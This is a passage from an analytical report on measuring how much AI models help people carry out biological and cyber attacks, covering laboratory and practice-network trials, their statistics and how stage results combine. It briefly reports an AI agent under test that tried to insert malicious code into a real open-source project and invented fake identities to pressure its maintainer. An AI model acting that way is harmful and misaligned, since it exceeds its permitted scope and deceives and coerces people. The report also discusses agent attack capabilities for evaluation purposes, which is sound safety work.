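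That conflict makes some findings more believable than others. When Anthropic reported that it could not rule out danger from Opus 4, it accepted the cost and inconvenience of stronger safeguards, so the finding is hard to dismiss as self-serving, though it could also advertise the model's capability. A reassuring result from a trial with a dozen participants deserves more suspicion, particularly if the company also chose the task, the time limit and the threshold.

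Trials that developers run themselves are weakest as evidence of a trend. People with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures on average than people with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful, but its users had three days instead of four, and with ten people per arm, the difference could easily be due to chance. Only a trial with an arm for each model could separate these explanations.

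Release schedules also complicate these trials. Anthropic ran its human trials for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview on earlier versions of the models, then used automated tests to argue that the released versions were equivalent. This is sensible if the automated tests measure the abilities that help people. If they miss one that improved late in training, the trial will understate how much the released model helps.

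An outside organisation could solve several of these problems by testing models from different developers in a single trial, with one task, one rubric and one control arm. The companies would supply versions without safeguards under contract. With 30 people per arm, four separate trials would need 240 participants, while one trial with four model arms and a shared control arm would need 150. The companies would have to submit their models at about the same time, which may be harder to arrange than funding.

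## Hands-on laboratory trials with harmless substitutes

Participants in the developers' trials wrote plans and protocols, and graders judged whether these would work. A laboratory trial replaces that judgement with a physical test, such as whether cells are still alive at the end of the week, so a participant with a good written protocol can still fail.

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually pick up by doing a task or watching someone else do it. An experienced biologist can see through a microscope that cells are unhealthy, while a novice first has to learn what healthy ones look like. The novice also has to operate the machines in the room, which may differ from the ones a model describes. A mistake that would lose a few marks on a written test can ruin an experiment and waste days. The person then has to work out which step went wrong, which the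 Hindustan Times calls an essential skill that a textbook alone cannot teach.

### Choosing a harmless substitute

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives the most detailed advice on choosing a harmless substitute task. The paper describes a 2025 pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory and lists five criteria for choosing the task, in order of importance. The table applies each criterion to the larger Active Site trial.

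| Criterion | Meaning | In the Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No likely mistake can produce a hazard | Met, with harmless organisms and unconnected tasks |
| Resolving | Few or no people without AI can finish | Met for the core tasks, but few people with AI finished either |
| Representative | The task fits a stated threat | Partly met, since participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory |
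| Segmented | People who fail one part can still attempt the next | Mostly met, though people had to keep cells alive before they could try to produce virus |
| Objective | Results depend little on an observer's opinion | Met, since instruments measured most results |

The second criterion prevents a ceiling effect, but the task must also not be too hard for people with the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making an easy task harder with time limits, missing reagents or mislabelled samples. Time limits are realistic for many attackers. Mislabelled samples make the task less representative because they mainly test whether people notice a trick.

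The difficulty of making a harmless substitute only partly reflects the difficulty of making the dangerous agent. Participants in the Active Site trial produced adeno-associated virus (AAV), which cannot replicate by itself. Active Site notes that AAV is generally thought simpler to build than influenza, so the same people would probably have succeeded less often with influenza.

It is harder to say whether *uplift* would be larger or smaller on the dangerous task. Popular harmless procedures have plenty of instructional videos and suppliers' guides, which help the control arm. The web has less information on rarer procedures, so a model could add more. But the model was trained on the same limited material, so it might also be wrong more often. A team could test this by giving novices two harmless tasks, one common and one obscure, and comparing the uplift on each.

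### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten laboratory employees who had never done this kind of work and randomly assigned five to use only the internet and five to use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone had about three days to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, and anyone who failed could try once more.

| | Internet only | o1 and internet |
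|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1 at the first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Then passed day 2 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Chance alone would produce a lead at least as large as the model arm's first-attempt lead about 26 percent of the time. That lead halved after people had a second try. A specialist also gave brief guidance to anyone who was stuck, so the later results partly measure the specialist's help. One person in each arm completed every step but had no detectable product, a kind of failure that a written test or checklist would miss.

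The pilot was more useful for its observations. Volunteers in an early version used ChatGPT with live video and voice, but they found it distracting and mostly used text instead. ChatGPT also told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, although some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. A model can therefore give correct information about biology and still fail to help a novice operate an unfamiliar machine.

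Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb for sample size. If an attacker has a 1 percent chance of giving up after each failure, the treatment arm should have about 100 people. The rule has a weak basis, because how readily people give up is a poor guide to how often they succeed. Even if 1 percent of people succeeded with the model, there would be only a 63 percent chance that a group of 100 included at least one of them.

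### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions, in the morning or the afternoon, five days a week. The treatment arm could consult models from several companies at once, with safety classifiers switched off.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory and work out how to use the equipment. They could make as many attempts as they liked and work on several tasks at once. Pipetting came first, but anyone still failing at it after ten days could move on.

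| Task | Treatment arm (77 people) | Control arm (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting: measure tiny volumes accurately | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture: keep human cells growing | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning: assemble two DNA molecules from supplied pieces | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
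| Virus production: make a harmless virus in cells | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification: measure the RNA in a sample | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |
| Cell culture, cloning and virus production together | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |

The last row is the primary endpoint, and it shows no sign of uplift. The treatment arm did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

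Hong and colleagues pool all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimate that access to AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 percent of novices complete a task without AI, the central estimate implies that about 14 percent would complete it with AI, with an interval from 7 to 26 percent. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5 percent. The earlier caveats about pooling also apply here.

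The clearest signs of help are in speed and partial progress. Half of the treatment arm had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, while the control arm took until about day 45. The treatment arm also needed a median of three attempts, compared with four in the control arm, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

A milestone is a useful measure of partial progress only if everyone who succeeds at the task has to pass it. Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task, but the one for virus production did not meet this condition. Ten people in each arm reached it, yet 14 people in the treatment arm succeeded at the whole task, so at least four succeeded without passing the milestone. This was possible because the milestone measured how many cells had taken up the DNA, whereas success depended on how much viral genetic material the sample contained.

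### How people used the models

Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI's models accounted for 42 percent of the total, Google's for 33 percent and Anthropic's for 26 percent.

The records from Anthropic's models did not include uploaded files, so some of the 40 percent of the treatment arm who seem never to have uploaded an image may have uploaded one to Claude.

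People in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video demonstrations may teach sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better than text. This is plausible, but the ranking compares all of YouTube with each model separately. Someone who relied on AI could divide the credit among three companies' products, so the ranking doesn't show that people found video more helpful than AI overall.

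The models may have replaced some of what videos teach, but the evidence is slight. In the control arm, people who searched YouTube more tended to succeed more often at cell culture, while in the treatment arm there was almost no such relationship. This difference between the arms could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

### Limits the authors acknowledge

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They simplified the cloning task, and participants had general chatbots instead of AI systems built for biology, which the authors say make fewer errors when analysing DNA sequences.

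Participants' freedom to choose tasks also complicates the single-task results. If a model saves someone a week on cell culture, she can spend that week on virus production. Because access is randomly assigned, the difference between the arms on virus production is still a fair estimate of the effect of access, but it cannot show whether the model helped with that task or only left more time for it.

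The study reports that cell culture success was much higher than anticipated, which challenges the idea that tacit knowledge makes cell culture hard for novices. However, the 55.3 percent success rate in the control arm was close to the 53 percent assumed in planning. More importantly, over half of the novices in that arm learned a delicate manual procedure from the web alone. If tacit knowledge were the main barrier everywhere, cell culture should have stopped far more of them.

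### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to the Hindustan Times. To find out how much harm those answers did, Rodriguez and colleagues read participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on molecular cloning, the one core task where the treatment arm did worse.

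Participants had to work out at a computer which of 17 supplied pieces of DNA to join, and how, before joining them at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces, only some of them right, and later used a wrong combination. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recorded what each person used in their last attempt.

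| Stage reached | People in the treatment arm | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people who seemed to have the right materials succeeded (21 percent), which made bench work look like the main obstacle. On the new count, only 29 people had a design that could have worked, and 41 percent of them succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues call 41 percent an upper bound on the bench success rate, because people with a wrong design might also have made mistakes at the bench.

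The recount also casts doubt on one of the 22 monitored steps, "Requested the correct materials," because it gave credit to people who had asked for many pieces without knowing which to use. A team should record which materials participants put into the experiment.

Rodriguez and colleagues then compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. They report that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and recommend the right pieces and the right method where an older model got both wrong. The newer models also handle poorly written prompts much better, which matters because novices often do not know which details to include. On this evidence, the trial's null result is a poor predictor of how much a 2026 model would help the same people.

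Still, the comparison concerns the quality of advice, and nobody has yet tested whether novices with the newer models succeed more often. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people left correct suggestions out of their final answers, and laboratory novices could likewise fail to follow correct advice.

### Manual skill or wrong advice?

The recount shows that design and bench work were barriers of similar size in the cloning task. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 had an unworkable design, and 17 of the other 29 failed afterwards. If all 60 had used a correct design and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If instead the 29 with a workable design had made no mistakes at the bench, all 29 would have completed it.

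Twenty-five successes would have been 32 percent of the treatment arm, compared with 18 percent of the control arm, and the difference would probably have been statistically significant. This assumes that people who chose a wrong design were as good at lab work as those who chose a right one, but they may have been less careful in general. If they had succeeded half as often, the treatment arm's rate would have been about 24 percent, and the trial could not have distinguished that from the control arm's rate.

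Better advice on cloning would have had a smaller effect on the primary endpoint. Only 14 people in the treatment arm produced enough virus, and four of them completed all three core tasks. Even if the other ten all failed at cloning because of a wrong design, a correct one would have let about four of them succeed, for a total of eight people, or 10 percent of the arm. Comparing that with the five people who succeeded in the control arm gives a p-value of about 0.29. Wrong advice at this step can explain why the models did not help with cloning, but the trial's main result would probably have been null anyway.

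The recount also cannot show that the models caused all the wrong designs, since many people in the control arm failed at the same task without a model. Some errors must have come from incomplete prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues expected the models to choose correctly if participants gave them enough context. Wrong answers to vague questions are partly the model's failure and partly the user's, and newer models seem to reduce both kinds of failure.

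The manual barrier looks more persistent, because better answers from a model do not make anyone's hands steadier. However, part of what people call manual skill is deciding what to try after a failure, and a model could help with that. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from the older LAB-Bench, tested how well AI agents make such decisions. It gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked for the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria.

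The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. An expert can supply such a hint, but a novice usually can't, so this weakness could limit novices more than trained people. The evidence is only indirect, because the tasks came from drug discovery and genomics research, where the next step is less obvious than in a standard procedure. Reilly and colleagues also based the scoring criteria on what the laboratory had decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice.

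If wrong advice was the main barrier, uplift should rise quickly as models improve. If it was manual skill, uplift should rise slowly until people have better ways to learn by demonstration, or a machine or another person to do the bench work. The evidence from cloning suggests that both mattered, and that a sizeable part of the barrier is already falling.

### What a repeat trial must change

A repeat trial needs a new control arm and should use current models, including agents that can open and analyse a sequence file. Those changes would update the result, but to learn how much each of the two barriers contributed to it, the team would have to vary them separately.

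One way is to randomly choose half of the people in each arm and give them a verified design before they go to the bench. This produces four groups.

| | Must produce their own design | Receive a correct design |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Both barriers, no AI | Bench barrier only, no AI |
| Models and internet | Both barriers, with AI | Bench barrier only, with AI |

If the models help only the people who must produce their own design, they are helping with the computer work. If they also help people who already have a correct design, they are helping with the bench work. Testing people who have a correct design (the right-hand column) is also more practical, because more of them will succeed. If 41 percent succeed without AI and 60 percent with it, a one-sided test with about 80 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

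The team should also give the model each participant's first question about the design again, with all the relevant files and details. If a wrong answer becomes right, the participant had left out information the model needed. If it stays wrong, the model lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. Saving the conversations in a replayable form would let researchers run the same check on later models.

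Live video is worth testing separately because a model that can see someone working might convey what text cannot, although the pilot's volunteers disliked live video and voice in 2025. A team could randomly assign half of the treatment arm to use video, after confirming that the model recognises the lab's machines.

Hong and colleagues describe other hands-on studies as rare, and as either short or limited to ten participants or fewer. They cite the Los Alamos pilot and work by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

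Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial and sees room to extend the method to doctoral students, chemical synthesis and specialised design software. The United Kingdom's AI Biosecurity Lab, set up in autumn 2026, could also take on the work, as one of its two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. According to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government will provide £100 million and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. If the lab ran a repeat trial, it would need firm rules on who decides what to publish, because up to two thirds of its money would come from companies whose models it was testing.

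## Adapting the design to offensive cyber operations

A cyber trial doesn't need a harmless substitute task, as a laboratory trial does, because participants can carry out a whole attack on a practice network. This is a set of computers that researchers build with known weaknesses and cut off from the outside world. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps to take over. A person would need about 20 hours to complete them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

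### What changes when the target is a network

Scoring is much easier. In a capture-the-flag challenge, researchers hide a string of text (the flag) where only someone who has completed the step can read it. A computer checks the answer, so the team doesn't need to train or blind graders. If every participant's copy of the network has different flags, researchers can also detect copying when someone submits another participant's flag. Automatic checks can still reward people who haven't done the task. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study in which people repair vulnerable code with or without a model, runs hidden tests once after the final submission to expose fake fixes.

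Attempts are also easy to repeat, because a team can restore the network from a saved copy. The team has to do this after every attempt, since any progress left on the network would help the next participant, who might be in the other arm. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, saw one AI model use progress that a different model had left behind.

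The practice network also has to be closed off from the internet. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, describes an incident during AISI's testing in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. People can look things up on a second computer with no connection to the practice network. An agent that searches and attacks from the same program needs stricter limits, such as a stored copy of reference pages instead of live web access.

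In a cyber study, the control arm needs free security programs as well as internet access without AI. These programs already find known weaknesses and automate routine steps, and a real beginner would use them. Without them, the control arm would do worse than real attackers, and the model would look more useful than it is. The team should install the same programs in every arm and list them in the report.

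Skilled attackers are easier to find than virologists, though not cheap. In each experiment in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), 19 or 20 skilled attackers worked on a simulated network for two eight-hour days. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a Stanford recruitment notice, offers experts $2,000 for about ten hours.

Skill varies so widely that a team should stratify participants by it. A short practical test would be a better basis for this than experience, which is a poor measure of skill. In the university contest studied in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), eight of the ten highest scorers had attended no more than two contests before. Some people who knew little about security but had often used AI for it also scored well.

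Researchers can help keep AI out of the control arm by reading the logs. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut?* describes a 2026 contest in which logs recorded some entrants acting faster than anyone could by hand, evidently by using AI agents.

Realism remains the main worry. One practitioner planning a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that if the environment isn't realistic, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" The same practitioner's model began to refuse far more requests. In a cyber trial, a change like that can mean that an agent that was carrying out actions only gives advice.

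The biggest departure from reality is that AISI's networks have no active defenders, and attackers face no penalty for setting off an alarm. If a model mostly helps people work quickly in ways that set off alarms, a trial on such a network will overstate uplift. A simple partial remedy is to record the alarms and also report how many steps each person completed before the first serious one. Live defenders would be better, but Sperisen and colleagues point out that such tests cost far more and that their results depend on how good the defenders are. Each defending team should therefore face equal numbers of people from every arm, without knowing who is in which arm.

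### One randomised trial and some looser comparisons

Few controlled studies exist. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), which AISI commissioned from RAND, seems to be the only published randomised trial of offensive work. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) tested the same volunteers without a model and then with one. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports results from NeuroGrid, a contest open to human teams and to teams with AI agents. On the defensive side, participants in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) looked for phishing emails and network intrusions.

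| Study | People | Task and time | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 62 Meta employees, half of them security experts | Two attack exercises, 1 hour each | No model first, then Llama 3 405B | Novices completed 22% more phases with the model, experts 6% fewer; neither significant |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157, from novices to technical users | Three attack chains, up to 8 hours | Chatbots or no AI, by random assignment | Easiest chain: +18 points for novices, +5 for technical users; uplift generally not significant |
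| NeuroGrid | 958 human teams, 120 with agents | 36 challenges, 72 hours | Teams entered as one type or the other | 73% of AI teams and 46% of human teams finished at least one challenge |
| Tang and colleagues | 41 contest participants | 17 new challenges, 24 hours | People with an assistant against agents alone | The best agent's score would have placed second |
| Tariq and colleagues | 58 | 34 on phishing, 24 on intrusions | With and without a model | Fewer false alarms on phishing and fewer missed intrusions with the model |

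In the Aguirre trial, almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains could hardly have shown uplift. Novices' 18-point gain on the easiest chain is imprecise. If half of the participants were novices, and about 20 percent of them succeeded without AI and 38 percent with it, the 95 percent interval for the gain would run from about −2 to +38 points. The same rough calculation gives an interval of −15 to +41 points for the difference between novices' uplift and other participants' uplift, so the trial is weak evidence that novices gain more.

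Novices in that trial gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as AI helping them get started rather than helping throughout. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40 percent of those needed at least three follow-ups, so the trial measured models with their safeguards on.

Wan and colleagues gave everyone the model second, so the novices' gain may partly reflect an hour of practice. They list this as a limitation, along with time pressure in the second session. Reversing the order for half of the volunteers would only partly solve the problem, because Tariq and colleagues found a learning effect when people went from working with a model to working alone. It is safer to use separate arms, with each volunteer working either with the model or without it.

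NeuroGrid is much larger, but its teams chose whether to compete as AI teams. The AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was 3.2-fold overall and 1.69-fold among the top 5 percent. The smaller advantage at the top could mean that AI helps weaker players most, or that the weaker teams that set up an agent were more serious than those that didn't. Hack The Box, the contest's organiser, calls it a controlled comparison, but says in ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) that its findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better".

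RAND's result went out of date almost immediately. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and a little human help when a process hung. The comparison isn't randomised, and the models changed in two ways at once, since they were newer and could act instead of only advising.

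### A trial with three arms

A trial can separate those two changes by giving one arm an assistant and another an agent built on the same model. Suppose a team has a 32-step network like AISI's and recruits 100 novices and 100 security professionals. Everyone takes a practical test, and the team randomly assigns people to arms within bands of similar scores. Each person then has 20 hours on the network.

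| Arm | What participants have | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tools | The web without AI, and standard security programs | 40 | 40 |
| Assistant | The same, plus a chatbot that cannot run anything | 40 | 40 |
| Autonomous agent | The same, plus the chatbot's model with the power to run commands on the practice network | 20 | 20 |

The primary endpoint is the number of steps completed. If scores within each population have a standard deviation of 6 steps, and the team wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-step gain from the assistant, it needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (6 ÷ 3)² ≈ 63 people per arm. If the practical test correlates at 0.6 with the outcome, adjusting for it cuts the required number by 36 percent, to about 40. The agent arm can be smaller because the agent's effect is probably larger. With 20 people in that arm and 40 in the comparison arm, the team could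 detect a gain of about 3.7 steps. At $25 an hour for novices and $200 for professionals, participants' pay comes to $450,000.

The second outcome is the time taken to reach, say, step 10. Suppose 40 percent of the control arm reach it, in 10 hours on average, and 80 percent of the assistant arm reach it, in 12 hours on average. Among those who reach it, the assistant seems to slow people down. If the team counts everyone else as taking the full 20 hours, the averages are 16 hours for the control arm and 13.6 for the assistant arm, so the assistant saves 2.4 hours.

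This may explain why the AI teams that solved challenges in NeuroGrid were slightly slower on average, even though they were several times faster among the top teams. AI may have helped slower teams solve challenges they would otherwise have failed. Aguirre and colleagues' estimate that novices finished 2.2 times faster with AI has a similar weakness, since it covers only novices who finished.

### When the agent can finish alone

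As in any study with an agent arm, the team should also run the agent alone. AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview alone, and it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. By May 2026, full completions had risen to 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the later GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the network.

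Suppose the invented trial gives these average scores.

| | Usual tools | Assistant | Agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 3 | 6 | 21 | 22 |
| Professionals | 14 | 17 | 24 | 22 |

The uplift from the agent splits into two parts:

uplift = (agent alone − person with usual tools) + (person with agent − agent alone)

For novices this is 19 − 1 = 18 steps, and for professionals 8 + 2 = 10. Nearly all of the novices' uplift comes from the agent's own ability, which the team could have estimated from automated runs and the control arm. Tang and colleagues saw something similar in their contest, where poor prompts held people back and agents that prompted themselves beat most of the human teams.

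When an agent can finish a task alone, human uplift is no longer the best primary measure. The agent's success rate, compared with that of people using ordinary tools, is quicker to measure and easier to update. Some researchers already use "uplift" this way. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues use a benchmark of eight tasks to study how models help low-skilled attackers. Such a benchmark shows what a model will supply, but measuring how much that adds requires a human baseline.

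The argument is limited because agents have finished alone mainly on networks without defenders. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that static practice networks are becoming easier for agents. On a defended network, an experienced person might add much more than 2 steps by noticing that defenders are watching. Even without defenders, the best human team in NeuroGrid solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

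Success per attempt also leaves out cost. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin et al., 2026) reports that some versions of its agent cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, though agents raised more false alarms and struggled with graphical programs. Suppose a professional succeeds in 60 percent of attempts at $1,200 each, and an agent in 30 percent at $200 each. The professional's success rate is twice as high, but if attempts are independent, $12,000 buys about six successes from ten professional attempts, or about 18 from 60 agent attempts.

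The scale of an operation depends on how much human attention each run needs. In a 40-hour week, one person can manage 40 runs that each need an hour of attention, or 480 that each need five minutes. A human trial is one of the few methods that can measure this. Participants could supervise several agents at once, with minutes of attention per completed network as the endpoint.

People also still choose the target and decide what to do after getting in. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who gave agents vague instructions and left most of the technical work to them. The records do not confirm that he made any money, and he revealed his name and home internet address to the agent. He would have counted as a success in a practice-network exercise that ends when a flag is captured. To test how people choose targets and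 use their access, a team could give participants a dozen invented companies with different defences and things worth stealing, let them choose which to attack, and score the value of what they reach before an alarm stops them.

Novices should also start with a bare laptop and install the agent themselves. Sperisen and colleagues say the harder challenges are now open to anyone who can install Claude Code, but note that some non-technical people may find the installation daunting. If the team installs the agent for the novices, it removes one of the few obstacles they still face.

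## Combining stage results and calibrating automated tests

A cyber trial can follow a whole attack on a practice network, but most biological studies cover only some of the stages. Anyone who wants to know how much a model changes the chance of a complete attack has to combine results from separate stages. If every stage must succeed, the overall success rate is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the success rate at that stage among people who have passed all the earlier ones. With three stages at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, 1.5 percent of attempts succeed. If a model raises the first rate to 0.7, the overall rate rises to 2.1 percent, or 1.4 times as high. The same 20-point gain at the last stage, from 0.1 to 0.3, would triple the overall rate to 4.5 percent.

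Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this product for cyber attacks but combine alternative routes differently. If an attacker can get into a network either by phishing or through a software flaw, with success rates a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). With rates of 10 and 5 percent, that is 14.5 percent. They then multiply the whole attack's success rate by the number of attempts a year and the harm per success. Most of the numbers are their own illustrative guesses. When they applied the same structure to biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number.

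### Why gains at each stage do not simply multiply

If five studies, each of a different stage, found that a model raised success 1.4-fold, multiplying their results would give an overall increase of about 5.4-fold (1.4⁵). This alarming estimate, built from five modest gains, is unreliable for several reasons.

The formula needs each stage's success rate among people who passed the earlier stages, but a separate study of each stage usually recruits new people. If the rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 came from three such studies, the overall success rate could be anywhere from zero, if nobody can do all three stages, to 10 percent, if everyone who can do the hardest stage can also do the other two.

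The Active Site trial allows a rough check, because the same people attempted all the tasks and those who failed at cloning still received what they needed for virus production.

| | Control arm | Treatment arm |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Product of the three rates | 1.2% (0.9 people) | 2.0% (1.5 people) |
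| People who completed all three | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

The product implies 1.6-fold uplift, while the observed risk ratio was 0.79. The trial was too small to rule out a ratio of 1.6, but the product clearly underestimates how many people finish. One reason is that virus production already requires living cells, so multiplying by the cell culture rate counts that obstacle twice. Leaving out that rate raises the predictions to only 1.7 and 2.2 people.

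The rest of the gap probably arises because the same people tended to succeed at both remaining tasks. In the control arm, at least 5 of the 14 people who succeeded at cloning also produced virus, compared with at most 4 of the other 62. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, an overlap that large would occur about 1 percent of the time.

A model can also change who reaches the later stages. For example, a study might have 100 participants, of whom 20 are skilled and pass each of two stages 90 percent of the time, while the other 80 pass each stage 20 percent of the time. Without a model, 34 people pass the first stage and about 19 pass both. If a model raises the unskilled participants' success rate at the first stage to 50 percent but has no effect on anyone's ability at the second, the number who pass the first stage rises 1.7-fold, to 58, but the number who pass both rises only 1.25-fold,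 to about 24. The success rate at the second stage falls from 57 to 42 percent, although the model has made nobody worse at it.

Retries usually shrink the relative gain from a model. If people have ten independent attempts at a stage, and a model raises success per attempt 1.4-fold, from 10 to 14 percent, the share who eventually pass rises only 1.2-fold, from 65 to 78 percent. Over five such stages, the combined gain is 2.4-fold, compared with 5.4-fold if each stage allowed one attempt. If more than 71 percent of people already pass a stage, its pass rate cannot rise 1.4-fold.

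Untested stages can raise or lower the overall gain. If an attack has a sixth stage that nobody has studied, the 5.4-fold estimate holds only if the model makes no difference there. If the model's advice halved the chance of success at that stage, the overall gain would fall to 2.7-fold, and if it doubled the chance, the gain would rise to 10.8-fold. Expert graders can roughly estimate success at stages that no trial has covered. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues had graders estimate the chance of success for each part of a plan and, separately, the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon. An analyst could multiply the estimates for the parts and compare the result with the estimate for the whole plan. A large gap would suggest that the graders saw the parts as related, or that their estimates were inconsistent.

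A single stage may also block everyone, with or without the model, in which case overall success stays at zero however much the model helps elsewhere. Ho and Berg write that automated tests arguably fail to measure the physical bottlenecks that make some people sceptical of AI-enabled weapons, though they are unsure how strong the sceptics' case is. Getting even 2 percent of people past a stage that otherwise blocks everyone could matter more than large gains at all the others, so a team that can fund only one study should test the suspected bottleneck.

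Forecasters seem to discount laboratory results when they think about whole attacks. When Parry and colleagues described a hypothetical fivefold uplift to them, they only about doubled their estimates of outbreak risk. They may have had the missing stages in mind, or thought that much of the risk comes from people who would not need a model's help.

### Carrying uncertainty through the chain

Multiplying best guesses gives a single number that doesn't show how uncertain each guess is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) accounts for this uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. For a chain of stages, a computer draws a value for each quantity from a distribution of plausible values, multiplies the draws, and records the product. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the products give an interval for the whole chain.

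For example, each of the five 1.4-fold gains might have a 95 percent interval from 0.89 to 2.2. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, simulation gives a combined gain of between about 2 and 15. However, the estimates may share a source of error. If all five studies recruited people who were unusually good at using AI, all five gains would be too high. In the extreme case where the errors are perfectly correlated, the interval runs from 0.89⁵ to 2.2⁵, or from about 0.56 to 52, so the model might hinder people or help them a great deal.

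Analysts who draw every stage independently may therefore report an interval that is far too narrow. When the inputs are expert opinions, analysts can reduce this risk by using one expert's estimates for every stage within a simulation round, since someone who is pessimistic about one stage is often pessimistic about the rest. Simulation can't correct for a missing stage, because it only varies the quantities the analyst included.

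*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents attacks as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which. In this network, each stage's success depends only on the stage before it. This is enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, because an attacker who has reached one stage must have passed all the earlier ones. But the network can't be used to calculate, for instance, how likely success is at one arbitrary stage given success at another.

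An end-to-end trial avoids these assumptions because each participant carries the same skills and mistakes from stage to stage, but it needs far more people. With a one-sided 5 percent test, a team needs about 71 people per arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 50 to 70 percent at the first stage. It needs about 6,100 per arm for the same chance of detecting the resulting rise in overall success from 1.5 to 2.1 percent.

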